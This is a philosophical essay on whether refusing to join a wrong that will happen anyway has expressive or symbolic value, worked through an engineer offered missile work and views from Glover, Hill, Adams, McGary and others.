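# The Expressive and Symbolic Value of Refusing to Take Part in Wrongdoing

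## The question: why refuse if it changes nothing?

People sometimes refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, even though they know it will go ahead without them. Conscripts have refused to fight in wars that other conscripts fought, and scientists have turned down weapons research that their colleagues carried out. Moral philosophers disagree about what good, if any, such a refusal does. One answer is that refusing expresses a stand against the wrong, which has value even when it changes nothing.

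Suppose a firm offers an engineer a well-paid job working on a guidance system for a missile. She believes the buyer will use the missile on civilians, and she thinks the project is gravely wrong. If she refuses, the firm will hire someone equally able who has no objection to the work and will finish it on the same day. The missile will be just as accurate, and the same people will die. Does she still have a reason to refuse?

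### Replaceability

The obvious reason to refuse harmful work is that doing it would cause harm. Replaceability, the fact that someone else will do the work if one refuses, seems to remove that reason. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates this with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had worked elsewhere, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so Sophie's choice to work there saves only one extra life a week.

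The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose the missile will kill a hundred people whether the engineer or her replacement builds it. Then her taking the job adds nothing to the death toll. If she were slightly better at guidance systems than the next candidate, she would add a few deaths. Refusing would lead to more deaths if she meant to work slowly and badly. MacAskill argues along these lines about a petrochemical engineer. The company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide if someone else takes the job, and an altruistic engineer can give away much of a large salary. So even the world's worst-off people would ask the altruistic engineer to take the job if they understood the situation.

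In real labour markets, someone who refuses a job may not be fully replaced. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) partially retracts the argument that refusing changes little because someone else will take the job, which the careers-advice organisation had promoted from its early days. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The offer usually goes to the top candidate, and the runner-up may be much worse. A runner-up who isn't hired also does something else, with effects that are hard to trace. And if a job does a lot of harm, preventing even half of it still prevents a lot. The organisation admitted that it had sometimes used a simpler version of the argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

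An actual engineer who is told "someone else will do it" should therefore ask how anyone knows. In the example, we assume it is certain so that we can isolate the expressive value of refusing. If her refusal saved even a few lives, that would be reason enough to refuse, and nobody could tell whether expression added anything.

### Glover's argument

The classic treatment of the problem is Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. Someone will always be willing to work as a contract killer or a police torturer, so the same excuse would apply to those jobs too. Most people will not take it seriously in such cases, but consequentialists,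 who judge actions wholly or mainly by their results, find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

Being replaceable is different from playing a small part in something large. Glover rejects smallness as an excuse, using a story about a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they return, but now they have scruples about harming anyone. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm, yet the whole village goes as hungry as before. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a perceptible harm has done a hundredth of it, not zero. This is a good answer to "my part is tiny", but it doesn't help the engineer, whose part may be large and will be done by someone else if she refuses.

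Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help either. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that once the act is fully described, this question gets the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did it. "What if every engineer worked on such missiles?" sounds damning, but it leaves out that an equally good engineer would otherwise take the job. The question no longer sounds damning if it asks about every engineer accepting such work whenever that is the case, because the missiles would get built either way.

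Side effects offer a more promising reason to refuse, and Glover makes a fairly strong case from them. The scientist who declines can look for useful research instead, whereas the rival who takes the weapons job probably does not choose work by its usefulness. A refusal on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science, while a candidate who merely lost out would complain about the shortage of jobs. The refuser can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Finally, taking work one despises can damage one's character, because a habit of deceit in one part of life spreads to others, and self-disgust can wear away the self-respect that moral conduct needs.

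Still, Glover grants that one can always construct a case where the side effects are too small to justify refusing. The scientist might be obscure, with a large family to feed and hardly any chance of another job. Glover accepts the excuse in such cases. He thinks that if the act really makes no difference, we should not look for an absolute prohibition to condemn it. Nor should we appeal to what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspects that the principle attracts people partly because they confuse judging persons with judging acts. They admire the courage and honesty of someone like Solzhenitsyn, and conclude that whatever such a person does must be right.

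That diagnosis is plausible for some admirers of refusal, but it does not examine the possibility that refusing has value as an expression. Glover comes closest to this in a short passage on voting in elections that one's own vote will not decide. He remarks that for many people voting is almost a sacred ritual, a solemn profession of faith that brings emotional satisfaction. He treats this as a minor factor, and he counts expression only as a feeling in the voter, to be considered alongside other people's feelings. Anyone who thinks the engineer's refusal has value as an expression must mean more than that it would make her feel better.

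### Refusal, complicity and expression

Refusing here means declining or ceasing to take part in an activity because one thinks it wrong. The engineer would be refusing if she accepted the post and resigned a year later because she had come to object to what the missile is for, but not if she turned the post down because the commute was too long.

Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit, by contributing to it or going along with it. If the engineer takes the job, her equations will guide the missile to its target. Someone else would have written equally good ones, but she still wrote these, just as a getaway driver still drove the car even if the gang had another driver waiting. Being replaceable doesn't erase her contribution, but it does raise doubt about whether contributing matters when the total harm stays the same.

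Expressive value is the value an act has because it expresses an attitude or conviction, whether or not anyone notices. The engineer's opposition to such weapons may be little more than an opinion until she acts on it by turning down the post.

Symbolic value is the part of expressive value that depends on what an act stands for under shared conventions. Suppose the firm once gave the engineer a medal and she now posts it back. People would understand this as a repudiation of the firm, but only because convention gives the return of an honour that meaning. The philosopher Robert Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, also treats the symbolic as one part of a broader expressive value, and holds that an action can be good or bad for what it stands for as well as for what it causes. Ryan Davis (2019) defends the idea in *Symbolic Values* but acknowledges that philosophers have long tended to regard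 such values as illusory or irrelevant.

Communication means getting an audience to recognise the attitude expressed. It is an effect, and it can fail. The recruiter may assume the engineer is holding out for more money, or may never open her message. In either case, she has expressed her opposition without communicating it.

The expressive claim is that refusing to take part in a wrong can have value even if it does nothing to change the wrong, because it expresses the refuser's opposition, and that this value is a reason to refuse. The reason need not be decisive. An engineer who could wreck the project from inside might have a much better reason to take the job.

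### Duty, integrity and later effects

People who defend apparently useless refusals often do so for reasons other than changing the outcome. Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from treating different claims as if they were the same.

Many people believe that some work is wrong whatever the consequences. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Michael Cholbi includes the work of assassins, torturers, the Mafia's bookkeepers, and researchers who develop ever more lethal microbes. 80,000 Hours similarly says that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. If morality forbids the missile job in this way, the engineer must decline it whether or not someone else would take it. But the reason is then what she would be doing to the victims, or helping others do to them, rather than what declining expresses.

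The difference shows when the work is more remote, such as redesigning the firm's staff car park. Few moral codes forbid that, but she might still see turning the firm down as a way of opposing what it makes. Glover objects that a list of prohibitions long enough to cover every case of this kind would be enormous, and that nobody has a criterion for what belongs on it. Cholbi, who believes in such prohibitions, concedes that a precise criterion is hard to find.

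Integrity concerns the fit between an act and the person who does it. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Bernard Williams says that someone who shows integrity acts from the "dispositions and motives which are most deeply his". Williams had earlier imagined George, a chemist who deeply opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, a more zealous rival will get the job. MacAskill allows that George may have a reason to decline, but points out how much this depends on George's own commitments. Young people choosing a career have often not yet formed deep commitments that a job could violate. Others serve their commitments best by doing work they loathe, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked in a capitalist family firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

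An expressive reason to refuse depends less on a person's past than a reason of integrity does. A graduate who had never thought about missiles before being offered a job working on them could still express her new opposition by declining. Integrity also doesn't guarantee that what a person expresses is worth expressing. A lifelong bigot who refuses to work with foreigners may be acting on his deepest convictions.

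A refusal may also have later effects outside the project. Glover writes, "Acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such effects can reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals. For example, a small party's good result persuades more people that it can win, which brings it more votes next time. Refusals might spread among engineers in the same way, until the firm really did struggle to fill its posts. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but a sensible consequentialist takes the chance of one into account.

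These are good reasons where they apply, but they are all about results. Suppose the engineer's letter gets lost and the firm, having heard nothing, hires the other candidate. Her refusal then can't set an example or start a spiral. Anyone who holds the expressive claim has to say that it still keeps some of its value. People who find that absurd probably valued the refusal for its influence.

### The self-protection charge

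If the engineer's refusal spares no victim, it seems to benefit only her. She keeps a clear conscience, a flattering self-image and perhaps a reputation for courage, and the missile still gets built. Thomas Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, records the suspicion that the motive is "simply a self-righteous desire to be, or appear, morally 'pure'", and Williams called this moral self-indulgence. The charge is more serious when other people suffer for the refusal, as they would if the engineer could have slowed the work down from inside. Glover recalls the old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion and starts to pull her from the lake of fire. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Whether the engineer resembles this woman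 depends on what the engineer cares about when she refuses, and on whether opposing a wrong can be anything other than a way of looking after oneself.

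## How declining to act can say something

Almost everyone in the world is not working on the engineer's missile, but hardly any of them are opposing it, since most have never heard of it. So if her refusal expresses opposition, something more than the fact that she isn't working on the missile must give it that meaning.

### Signs and testimony

Adams bases his account of testimony on the difference between natural signs and conventional symbols. Cause and effect connect a natural sign to what it signifies. In the days of oil lamps, a light burning late at night was a sign of a diligent student because diligent students did burn oil at that hour, not because people had agreed on what the light meant. A conventional symbol, such as a word or a salute, has its meaning only because people share a practice of using it that way.

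Actions and statements can both mislead. Householders leave lights on when they go out so that burglars will think someone is at home. Adams observes that even people who would hesitate to lie to a burglar have no qualms about doing this. They aren't lying, because they aren't testifying to anything. To testify is to commit oneself, and people can do that only within a system of conventions, such as a language, through which they understand one another's intentions. Because no such convention covers leaving a light on, people who do it aren't violating one, as a liar would be.

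By itself, the engineer's refusal of a large salary is a natural sign, which gives some evidence that she cares about something more than the money. But if she refused because she had a better offer from a bank, anyone who took her for a pacifist has guessed wrong, and she hasn't lied. Her refusal can be testimony against the missile only if people share some understanding that declining such work counts as opposing it.

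Sometimes people already share an understanding of what an act expresses, so declining to do it is expressive too. Adams uses the example of the Hitler salute. Germans gave it to express loyalty to the regime, so anyone who kept an arm down while a whole café saluted was plainly withholding that loyalty. By contrast, taking a job expresses little about the product, because people take jobs for the pay or the hours. We don't usually suppose that someone who packs biscuits has strong views about them. Turning down a job therefore doesn't express much either, unless the setting gives the refusal more meaning.

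### What a silence answers

In *Eloquent Silences*, Tanesini (2017) examines how a setting can give meaning to someone's conduct even when she neither acts nor speaks. In themselves, all silences are the same. People communicate nothing by their silence when they are asleep, reading in a library, or pausing for breath. A long hesitation may be evidence that someone is undecided, but it is usually only a natural sign, not an intended message. Silence becomes a communicative act when a person keeps silent to make her position plain and intends others to see that she is doing so.

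People can see what a silence means when it answers something. Conversation is full of pairs, such as a question and its answer, a request and the response, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. If a friend asks "Are you still mad at me?" and gets no reply, the answer is yes. When police ask a dissident for the names of other activists and she stays silent, she is refusing to give them. At a wedding, the congregation's silence means assent because the minister has just told anyone with an objection to speak up. In each case, the silence gets most of its meaning from what was said just before it.

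Tanesini also distinguishes keeping silent, which is an act, from merely not remarking on something, which is an omission. Suppose a guest at a tea party calls an absent woman an old bag. If the others chat on as though nothing had happened, they let the remark pass. If they fall silent until someone brings up the weather, they show that the remark was out of order.

Silence can say something even when nobody has asked for speech, because custom can be enough, as when athletes stay silent during the national anthem. In 2013 a performance artist in Turkey, known as the standing man, began a silent protest against the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Hundreds of people joined the protest. Such silences have an advantage over words because a silent protester shows her unwillingness instead of reporting it, so even an audience that distrusts her can see it. But Tanesini acknowledges that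 silence is mostly a last resort for people with little power.

A job offer calls for a reply. The engineer differs from the millions of other people who aren't building the missile because someone asked her to build it and she said no. But with a plain "no" she tells the recruiter only that she won't take the job, not what she thinks of missiles. If he asked whether she objected to the firm's products and she looked at him without a word, her silence would answer that question.

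### Protest as a speech act

A speech act is something a person does by speaking or by an equivalent gesture, such as promising, warning or apologising. The philosophers Chrisman and Hubbs argue in *Protest and Speech Act Theory* that protest is also a speech act, even when the protesters use no words. They begin with the 2018 football World Cup final, when four women in security uniforms ran onto the pitch and stopped play. Spectators could reasonably have thought the women just wanted attention. A Facebook post then explained that they belonged to the Russian protest group Pussy Riot and were making demands of Vladimir Putin's government.

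On this account, a protest has an object (what the protester opposes), a redress (what she wants done about it), and a means (how she conveys both). The means can be a refusal. Suppose a coach orders a youth football team to run laps and the players sit down. They may be lazy or exhausted, but if they are objecting to the order and calling on the coach to be less demanding, sitting down is a protest.

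The person who could provide the redress, whom Chrisman and Hubbs call the addressee, need not be the protest's main audience. People in a small Idaho town can protest against Donald Trump's immigration policy without expecting him to hear of it, so long as he could. They may instead hope to reach their neighbours. But a protest must be public enough for some general audience to be aware of it. Using a megaphone outside a company's headquarters to object to its policy is a protest, but complaining to co-workers or telling one's boss in confidence is not.

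A protest needs an audience that understands what the protester opposes and wants, but it can fail to move anyone and still be a protest. Chrisman and Hubbs compare protesting with warning. The Trojans ignored what Cassandra said about the wooden horse, but she still warned them, because they understood that she was trying to alert them to a danger. To persuade them, she would also have had to get them to act on what she said.

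A protest also needs reasons that would entitle anyone to object. When an airline bumps a passenger off a full flight and he shouts that he has to get home tonight, he opposes something and demands redress, but Chrisman and Hubbs classify this as a complaint because his reasons are particular to him. Similarly, the engineer is explaining a preference if she says that building missiles would make her miserable, but offering a reason that the recruiter or anyone else could share if she says that the buyer will use them on civilians.

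A person can still refuse without protesting. Chrisman and Hubbs hold that people protest only about what is in someone else's power. Pussy Riot can protest against Putin's policies, but he cannot protest against theirs, because he can punish them. The engineer controls her own labour, so she can withhold it without asking anyone for anything. Cancelling the missile is up to the firm, and her refusal becomes a protest only if she calls for that or for some other change.

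### Who fixes the meaning

The engineer may intend her refusal as a stand against the missile while everyone who hears of it takes it for a bargaining tactic. According to Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, her intention matters but does not settle what she has expressed. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, even though she does not want to communicate it. Whether an act adequately expresses an attitude depends on a public standard, and a person can fail to meet it without knowing.

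People can express an attitude without meaning to. Teenagers who honk a car horn at night to call a friend mean only to signal to him, but their thoughtlessness expresses a lack of consideration for the neighbours. A visitor from another culture may not know that he is showing disrespect by failing to shake hands. People can also act on attitudes they have not noticed in themselves, as when a book reviewer's unconscious contempt for a novelist leads her to read every sentence as simple-minded.

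Majority opinion doesn't settle what an act means either. Anderson and Pildes hold that public meaning results from how an act fits with a community's other norms and practices. So the engineer's refusal means what someone who knew the setting could reasonably take it to mean, even if she or the recruiter understands it differently.

Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, argues that this account is inconsistent when applied to groups. Anderson and Pildes need it to cover groups because they want to explain what governments express through laws. They hold that a group has an attitude only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it. On the theory of group belief they draw on, this means that the members have openly declared their willingness and all know that they have. They also say that expressing an attitude reveals something that is really there, yet they allow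 that a group, like a person, may be unaware of what its act expresses. Blackburn replies that a group cannot reveal an attitude it doesn't know about if its only attitudes are those its members have knowingly affirmed.

Suppose twenty of the firm's engineers resign together over the missile, and a newspaper says the walkout expresses contempt for soldiers. The engineers never agreed on any such attitude, so by the rule about joint commitment, the group doesn't hold it and the walkout cannot have revealed it.

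The legal scholar Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, answers that an act can reveal something about an agent without revealing everything the act means. He imagines a naive legislature that sets up "separate but equal" schools out of respect for different cultural traditions. Given the country's history, the law has a racist meaning, but it reveals the legislators' carelessness. They have also committed themselves to something they didn't understand, like a man who mishears "Amsterdam is ugly" as "Amsterdam is lovely" and says he agrees.

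This removes the contradiction, but only by letting an act's public meaning differ from the attitude behind it. That may be acceptable for laws, which can insult people whatever the legislators felt, but it helps a refuser less. If the engineer's refusal looked like opposition to the missile when she only preferred the bank's offer, it would have no expressive value, because she had no such conviction to express. She still escapes the original contradiction, because a single person, like the book reviewer, can hold an attitude without noticing it.

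Blackburn's second doubt is more troublesome for her. He says that contested cases have no single public meaning, only the different interpretations of different groups. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A journal will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. Each of the three editors thinks the paper fails a different one of these tests and passes the other two, so all three vote to reject it. The author, who wrote about Jacques Derrida, concludes that the journal considers Derrida unimportant. But two of the three editors think the topic is important, and "unoriginal" or "unscholarly" would explain the rejection just as well.

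Blackburn's remedy is a test he calls Credibility. We may say that a group is committed to a belief if there is no other credible way to make sense of its open declarations. Suppose black people live south of a river and white people live north of it, and a club bars everyone from the south side, though no member has ever mentioned race. If nobody can think of a sane reason for the club to care about the river, we may interpret the rule as racist. The test requires more than finding the most likely explanation, because an explanation with a probability of 0.2 is still probably wrong, even if each of the eight alternatives has a probability of only 0.1.

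He designed the test for groups, but it also works well for a lone refuser. The public meaning of her refusal is clear to the extent that the setting, or what she says, rules out other credible explanations for it.

### Four versions of the engineer

Suppose first that she declines the job and gives no reason. Her reason could be the salary, the commute, a sick parent, another offer or an objection to missiles. Even if the objection seemed the most likely, the recruiter would have little ground for believing it was her reason. Nor can he conclude that she approves of the firm. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that in a conversation we may assume, by default, that a person who hears a claim and stays silent accepts it. By that rule, if the recruiter said the missile would save lives and she didn't object, he could assume she agreed. Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that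 the reasons for silence are too varied, and too often hidden, to support any such default. People keep quiet because they are shy, tired, afraid or worried about an ill relative, and a job candidate may do so just to end a phone call politely.

So her "no" alone does not publicly count as a stand for or against the missile. It still has some expressive value, since she has acted on her conviction and given up the job, but it has hardly any symbolic value unless the setting supplies it. If she had joined hundreds of engineers in pledging never to work for the firm, the meaning of her "no" would be unmistakable.

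In the second version she testifies, by telling the recruiter that she won't take the job because the buyer will use the missile on civilians. Jonker (2026), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, calls such acts performances. By thanking, apologising or stating something, a speaker commits herself to an attitude whether or not she has it. A man who says sorry without remorse has still apologised, which is why others can reproach him for not meaning it. If the engineer goes to work next month for a rival that supplies the same buyer, the recruiter can call her a hypocrite, which he couldn't have done if she had given no reason. But she has told only one person, in private, so by the standard of Chrisman and Hubbs she has not protested. She hasn't asked the recruiter to cancel the missile, which he probably has no power to do.

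A public resignation can meet every requirement of a protest. Suppose she took the job, worked there for a year and now publishes a letter saying that she is leaving because of the sale. She calls on the directors to cancel it, and she wants her colleagues and the public to know why she is going. Resigning in protest is a familiar convention, so her act also has symbolic value. It is still a protest if the directors ignore her. Without the letter, though, her departure might be as puzzling as the pitch invasion was before the Facebook post. Even with the letter, other interpretations may remain credible, especially if the firm had just passed her over for promotion. And because she worked on the missile for a year, her resignation can express that she will no longer take part in it, but not that she never did.

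The engineer who takes the job and objects from inside may be able to say more than the others, although she is not refusing. She knows the design and the customer, so she can raise a precise objection at every meeting, and her colleagues and boss may understand it clearly. But Chrisman and Hubbs do not count complaining to colleagues or speaking to the boss in confidence as protest. To protest in their sense, she would have to go public, and she might then lose the job.

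Her silences are also hard to interpret. Lackey points out that people can expect others to take only so many of their objections seriously, so they have to choose which to make. Colleagues soon stop listening to someone who quibbles at every meeting. People with little power often can't risk objecting at all. So if the engineer says nothing on Tuesday, her colleagues shouldn't assume she agrees. She can also refuse in small ways, such as leaving her glass on the table when everyone else drinks to a successful test.

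Still, she goes on working on the missile. Anyone who knew both her objections and her work could reasonably conclude that she had serious reservations, but not that she thought the project too wrong to take part in. She may privately think it is and be staying only to slow it down, but then she has to hide her real position for the plan to work. The other three engineers can each express an unwillingness to take part by what they do, though the first leaves others to guess why.

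### If the conventions changed

Much of what these engineers express depends on convention, and people can change conventions. This possibility is central to a dispute about markets. Critics of trade in sex, or of betting on when strangers will die, often say that such trade expresses a degrading attitude even if it harms nobody. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski replied in *Markets Without Symbolic Limits* (2015). As Jonker presents their argument, if a market is wrong only because of what it means, we can either get rid of the market or change the meaning, and since markets distribute goods efficiently, we have at least some reason to change the meaning. Activists made this kind of change in the 1980s when they reclaimed the insult "queer".

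A similar argument applies to refusing. If taking the missile job signifies support for the missile only by convention, and that convention keeps conscientious people out of good jobs, perhaps we should drop the convention. Everyone could agree that employees express nothing about what their employers make, as we nearly do already for most jobs.

Adams had answered a closely related worry in 1997, that it seems odd to value an act for a meaning it does not have by nature. He replied that people value expressing loyalty to something good or opposition to something bad, not raising an arm or making certain sounds as such. He thinks such expression is good in itself, although its form is "variable and conventional". If the conventions changed, people would express their opposition in some other way, and it would matter just as much. But they would still need some conventions. A dog can dislike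 harsh treatment, but it cannot be against meanness in general, because it has no symbols with which to take such a position.

Adams's answer is a good defence of expressing opposition, but a weaker defence of refusing. Suppose that, by convention, engineers expressed opposition to a weapon by wearing black armbands while they built it. The engineer could then express her opposition and keep her salary, and Adams's answer gives her no reason to refuse instead. The natural reply is that the armband would be unconvincing because she would still be building the missile she opposed. That seems right, but it relies on the fact that her work contributes to the missile, which no convention can change.

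Jonker has since narrowed the dispute. Smoke can mean fire because fire causes it, or war because people have agreed on the signal, and they can revise only the agreed meaning. Changes in convention affect performances less than other conventional meanings. If "I promise" changed its meaning tomorrow, everyone who used it to make a promise today would still have made one. Even so, Jonker concludes that expressive objections to a market depend on facts about the society around it, so they cannot show that the market is wrong everywhere and always.

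The engineer does not need to show anything so general, because she is answering one job offer in a society whose conventions she didn't choose. Jonker accepts that the meaning of a particular blackface performance probably can't be revised, whatever might happen to the practice over time. The same holds for a particular refusal. Perhaps in fifty years nobody will see any significance in turning down a job at a missile firm, but the engineer has to answer under today's conventions.

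## Thomas Hill on symbolic protest and dissociation

Thomas Hill's article on symbolic protest, first published in 1979, is about people who make their opposition plain but wonder what good it does. The reasons to protest a serious injustice are usually obvious. People want to stop it, keep it from happening again, or at least touch some consciences in a way that may do good elsewhere. But Hill is interested in cases where protesters have no reasonable hope of any of this. The wrongdoers will not change course, the protesters may suffer for speaking out, and in the long run the protest may harm others as much as it helps them.

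Hill's puzzle arises when a protest's chance of making a difference is too small to matter, or is offset by the protest's likely bad effects. Not every failed protest fits this description. In 2003, 1.5 million people demonstrated in London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain went to war anyway. But as LSE's *What's the point of protest* (2023) notes, the chance of making a difference can justify a protest beforehand even if it turns out to make none.

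People react to such cases in opposite ways. Some admire anyone who denounces injustice at personal risk, and say that we cannot stand by in silence. Others think a protest is foolish if it helps nobody and endangers the protester, and they suspect self-righteousness. Hill finds the second reaction easy to understand because it reflects the consequentialist view that nobody has to take a risk unless some good will probably come of it. The first is harder because its defenders have to explain what the protest is for.

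### What symbolic protest is for

In a passage of his article available on the text-to-speech site Woord, Hill proposes, as "one conception worth exploring", that symbolic protesters' immediate aim is to dissociate themselves from evil. He first sets aside the ideas that they are obeying familiar moral rules, avoiding complicity, relieving their own discomfort or taking retribution.

Dissociation means separating oneself, in attitude and outward action, from a wrong done by a group one belongs to. It involves more than refusing to do evil or to help others do it, which Hill regards as uncontroversial. People can associate themselves with a wrong just by condoning it, even if they contributed nothing to it. Suppose some men drive a family out of their village, and a neighbour who stayed in bed all night tells them the next morning that they did the right thing. He has sided with them, though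 he injured nobody. A person can dissociate himself from a corrupt group by trying to prevent its injustices and, where the context is right, by protesting, denouncing what it does and taking a symbolic stand with the victims.

Hill seems to use "complicity" to mean only contributing to a wrong. In the broader sense, the approving neighbour is complicit too, and could stop being complicit by dissociating himself.

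By this standard, the engineer must do more than refuse to build the missile to dissociate herself from it. If she turned the job down with a note wishing the project success, she would give the firm no help but would still condone the missile. A retired schoolteacher whom no arms firm would ever hire, however, could dissociate himself from his country's arms sales by denouncing them. So if Hill is right, the value he describes comes less from the engineer's not working on the missile than from the stand she takes by declining.

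### Attitude, act and real opposition

Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, sets out Hill's conditions for dissociation alongside those of several later philosophers. For Hill, inward disapproval is not enough, so an employee who loathes the missile but cheerfully works on it every day has not dissociated himself from it. Nor is an empty gesture enough, such as signing a petition against the missile because everyone else at the lunch table was signing. According to Zheng, these philosophers agree that a person must condemn what her group is doing, and must also act on that attitude, or at least express it, in a way that others can recognise as opposition.

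An engineer who declines the job therefore passes the test if she tells the recruiter about the civilians, but not if she gives no reason.

Hill's other condition, Zheng reports, is that symbolic protest counts as dissociation only when someone has no opportunity for genuine opposition. Hill also treats the likelihood of improving matters as one factor in how praiseworthy dissociation is. Suppose the engineer knows that an export regulator would block the sale if he saw a document the firm showed her at her interview. Under Hill's condition, an eloquent letter to the recruiter would not be enough, because she has an opportunity to oppose the sale itself.

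This condition does a lot to protect Hill's view from the suspicion of self-righteousness. Someone who cares about the missile's victims will help them if she can, and it would be odd for her to prefer a gesture. Hill himself thinks it seems self-righteous, and unnecessary, for people to keep announcing that they are not members of the guilty group. But the condition doesn't reveal the motives of someone who can only make a gesture, so Bernard Williams's worry about self-indulgent motives applies to her.

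Requiring people to exhaust every other option first could also mean that symbolic protest rarely has value, since few people have nothing else they could try. An engineer with free evenings could write to legislators, or give money to a group that campaigns against the sale. Her refusal might never count if she had to do all such things first.

A more sensible reading of Hill's condition is that she must not let a gesture replace something useful. Turning down the job takes a few minutes, so she can still campaign in the evenings. The gesture would conflict with useful action if she already worked at the firm and planned to resign publicly, because she would lose access to the document the regulator needs. On this reading, she must stay until she has copied it.

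### Blame for standing by

Hill asks whether people have a reason to dissociate themselves. McGary's *Morality and Collective Liability* (1986) makes the stronger claim that people who fail to do so can be liable for a practice they never took part in. McGary was answering the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who had denied in 1968 that white southerners as a group were liable for racial discrimination, or Americans as a group for atrocities in Vietnam.

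McGary agrees with Feinberg that it would be unjust to hold someone legally liable for what other members of his race did. But moral norms have sanctions too, because people withhold favours from those who break them, and this can seriously affect their lives. McGary also wants to show that when victims of an unjust practice claim restitution, nobody can dismiss the claim merely by saying that he personally did nothing.

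One of his examples is blockbusting. An estate agent sells a house in an all-white neighbourhood to a black family for less than its market value. He knows white families will then move out and he can sell their houses to black buyers at a large profit. On McGary's view, white people who have never sold a house may share liability for this practice if they meet certain conditions.

They must know about the practice, or be at fault for not knowing. McGary gives the example of a tour guide who tells his party to drink from a stream without checking the water. If it is contaminated, the guide can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know, though he could if he had tested the water and missed only some highly improbable bacterium. They must also identify with the group that carries on the practice, fail to separate themselves from it sufficiently, and have no good strategic reason for that failure.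 McGary joins these last conditions with "or". Taken literally, that would make a secret agent liable for collaborating with a tyrant in order to bring him down, since the agent has failed to dissociate himself. But McGary explicitly says that such a person is not liable, so he presumably means that all the conditions must hold.

McGary argues that identifying with a group matters even when one does nothing else for it, because emotional support helps the group to remain powerful. Its members also gain a sense of security from belonging to a powerful group. This is harmless in most groups, but when the group is oppressive and its members' sense of security contributes to other people's disadvantage, he thinks this is enough to make them liable. His argument is therefore partly causal. He holds that white residents' loyalty helps to keep the wrong going, not that they are tainted by a wrong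 they have no connection with.

McGary also demands more than Hill does. Publicly denouncing a practice is enough only if a person can do nothing else, and she must also refuse to profit from it. Usually she will have to take direct action. How much she must do depends on her power, her time and the risk she would run. He insists that the standard is realistic, because nobody has to travel great distances or spend more than a modest sum. Even when slavery was legal in the United States, Americans could dissociate themselves from it by joining the abolitionists.

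The philosopher Tracy Isaacs is less willing to excuse people. *Isaacs (2011) Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts (5) Ch. 4* (Soyo_Kim, 2025) reproduces part of a chapter whose main example is the Canadian Red Cross. In the 1980s its executives decided not to screen blood donors and resisted growing evidence that blood could transmit AIDS. Many people who received the blood died. Isaacs holds the executives responsible for what their positions enabled them to do. Employees who only carried out tasks had far less influence and are less likely to be at fault. But even members who are powerless to stop a wrong are blameworthy if they don't distance themselves from it by questioning it or refusing to participate.

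Zheng takes Isaacs to require an act that puts the employee's job at risk. In the milder wording that Soyo_Kim reproduces, employees must distance themselves even if they might lose their jobs. On this version, the risk does not excuse employees from dissociating, but an act of dissociation need not be risky. This is more plausible, because an engineer whose firm would never dismiss her for objecting has just as much reason to object, and a risk of dismissal would not make her objection more sincere.

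Zheng explains that the more someone gives up by acting, the stronger the sign that she wants to separate herself from her group. If the engineer has five other offers at the same salary, the recruiter learns little about her convictions from her refusal. He would learn much more if she had been out of work for a year. But her conviction could be the same in both cases, so the size of the sacrifice affects what others may conclude about her more than it affects whether she has dissociated herself.

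### Räikkä's doubt about symbolic protest

Juha Räikkä (1997) denies that purely symbolic protest can free anyone from blame. The manuscript *Rogue Opposition* discusses his argument in detail, including his imaginary case of an ethnic group that practises human sacrifice. Most of its members mistakenly believe there are medical reasons for the sacrifices. They value health, as outsiders do, and could learn the truth from well-equipped libraries nearby. Nobody is more to blame than anyone else.

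Some people would say that a member of this group can clear himself by protesting, even if his protest has no chance of doing any good. Räikkä rejects this view, which he calls the most extreme version of the idea that opposition excuses. Genuine opposition must not come far too late, use an inefficient method or do more harm than it prevents. A member who denounces a ritual killing only after it has happened, and with no one there to hear him, has not genuinely opposed it.

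Someone who genuinely opposes a practice may still bear some responsibility for it. In Räikkä's story, the members will take an opponent seriously only if he takes part in the ceremony, so he has to support the practice to have any influence over it. Zheng's everyday parallel is a campaigner who adds to carbon emissions by travelling to a conference to protest against inaction on climate change.

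Hill and Räikkä disagree less than it first appears, because Räikkä asks whether a protest excuses someone who would otherwise share the blame, while Hill asks why a protest might be worth making. A man who has lived for years on the profits of slavery does not remove his share of the blame by denouncing slavery on his deathbed, but it is still better for him to denounce it than to die approving of it.

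People who can't stop a wrong also probably don't always need an excuse. Räikkä examines a common view that not every member of a group is responsible for an evil practice if some of them have reason to think that opposing it would be completely futile. Zheng similarly cites Michael Zimmerman for the idea that people may not be blameworthy for failing to dissociate themselves when they have good reason to believe they cannot end the practice. If that is right, a silent bystander in a truly hopeless case may already be blameless. Protesting would then not protect him any further from blame, so he would need Hill's reason, or one like it, to protest.

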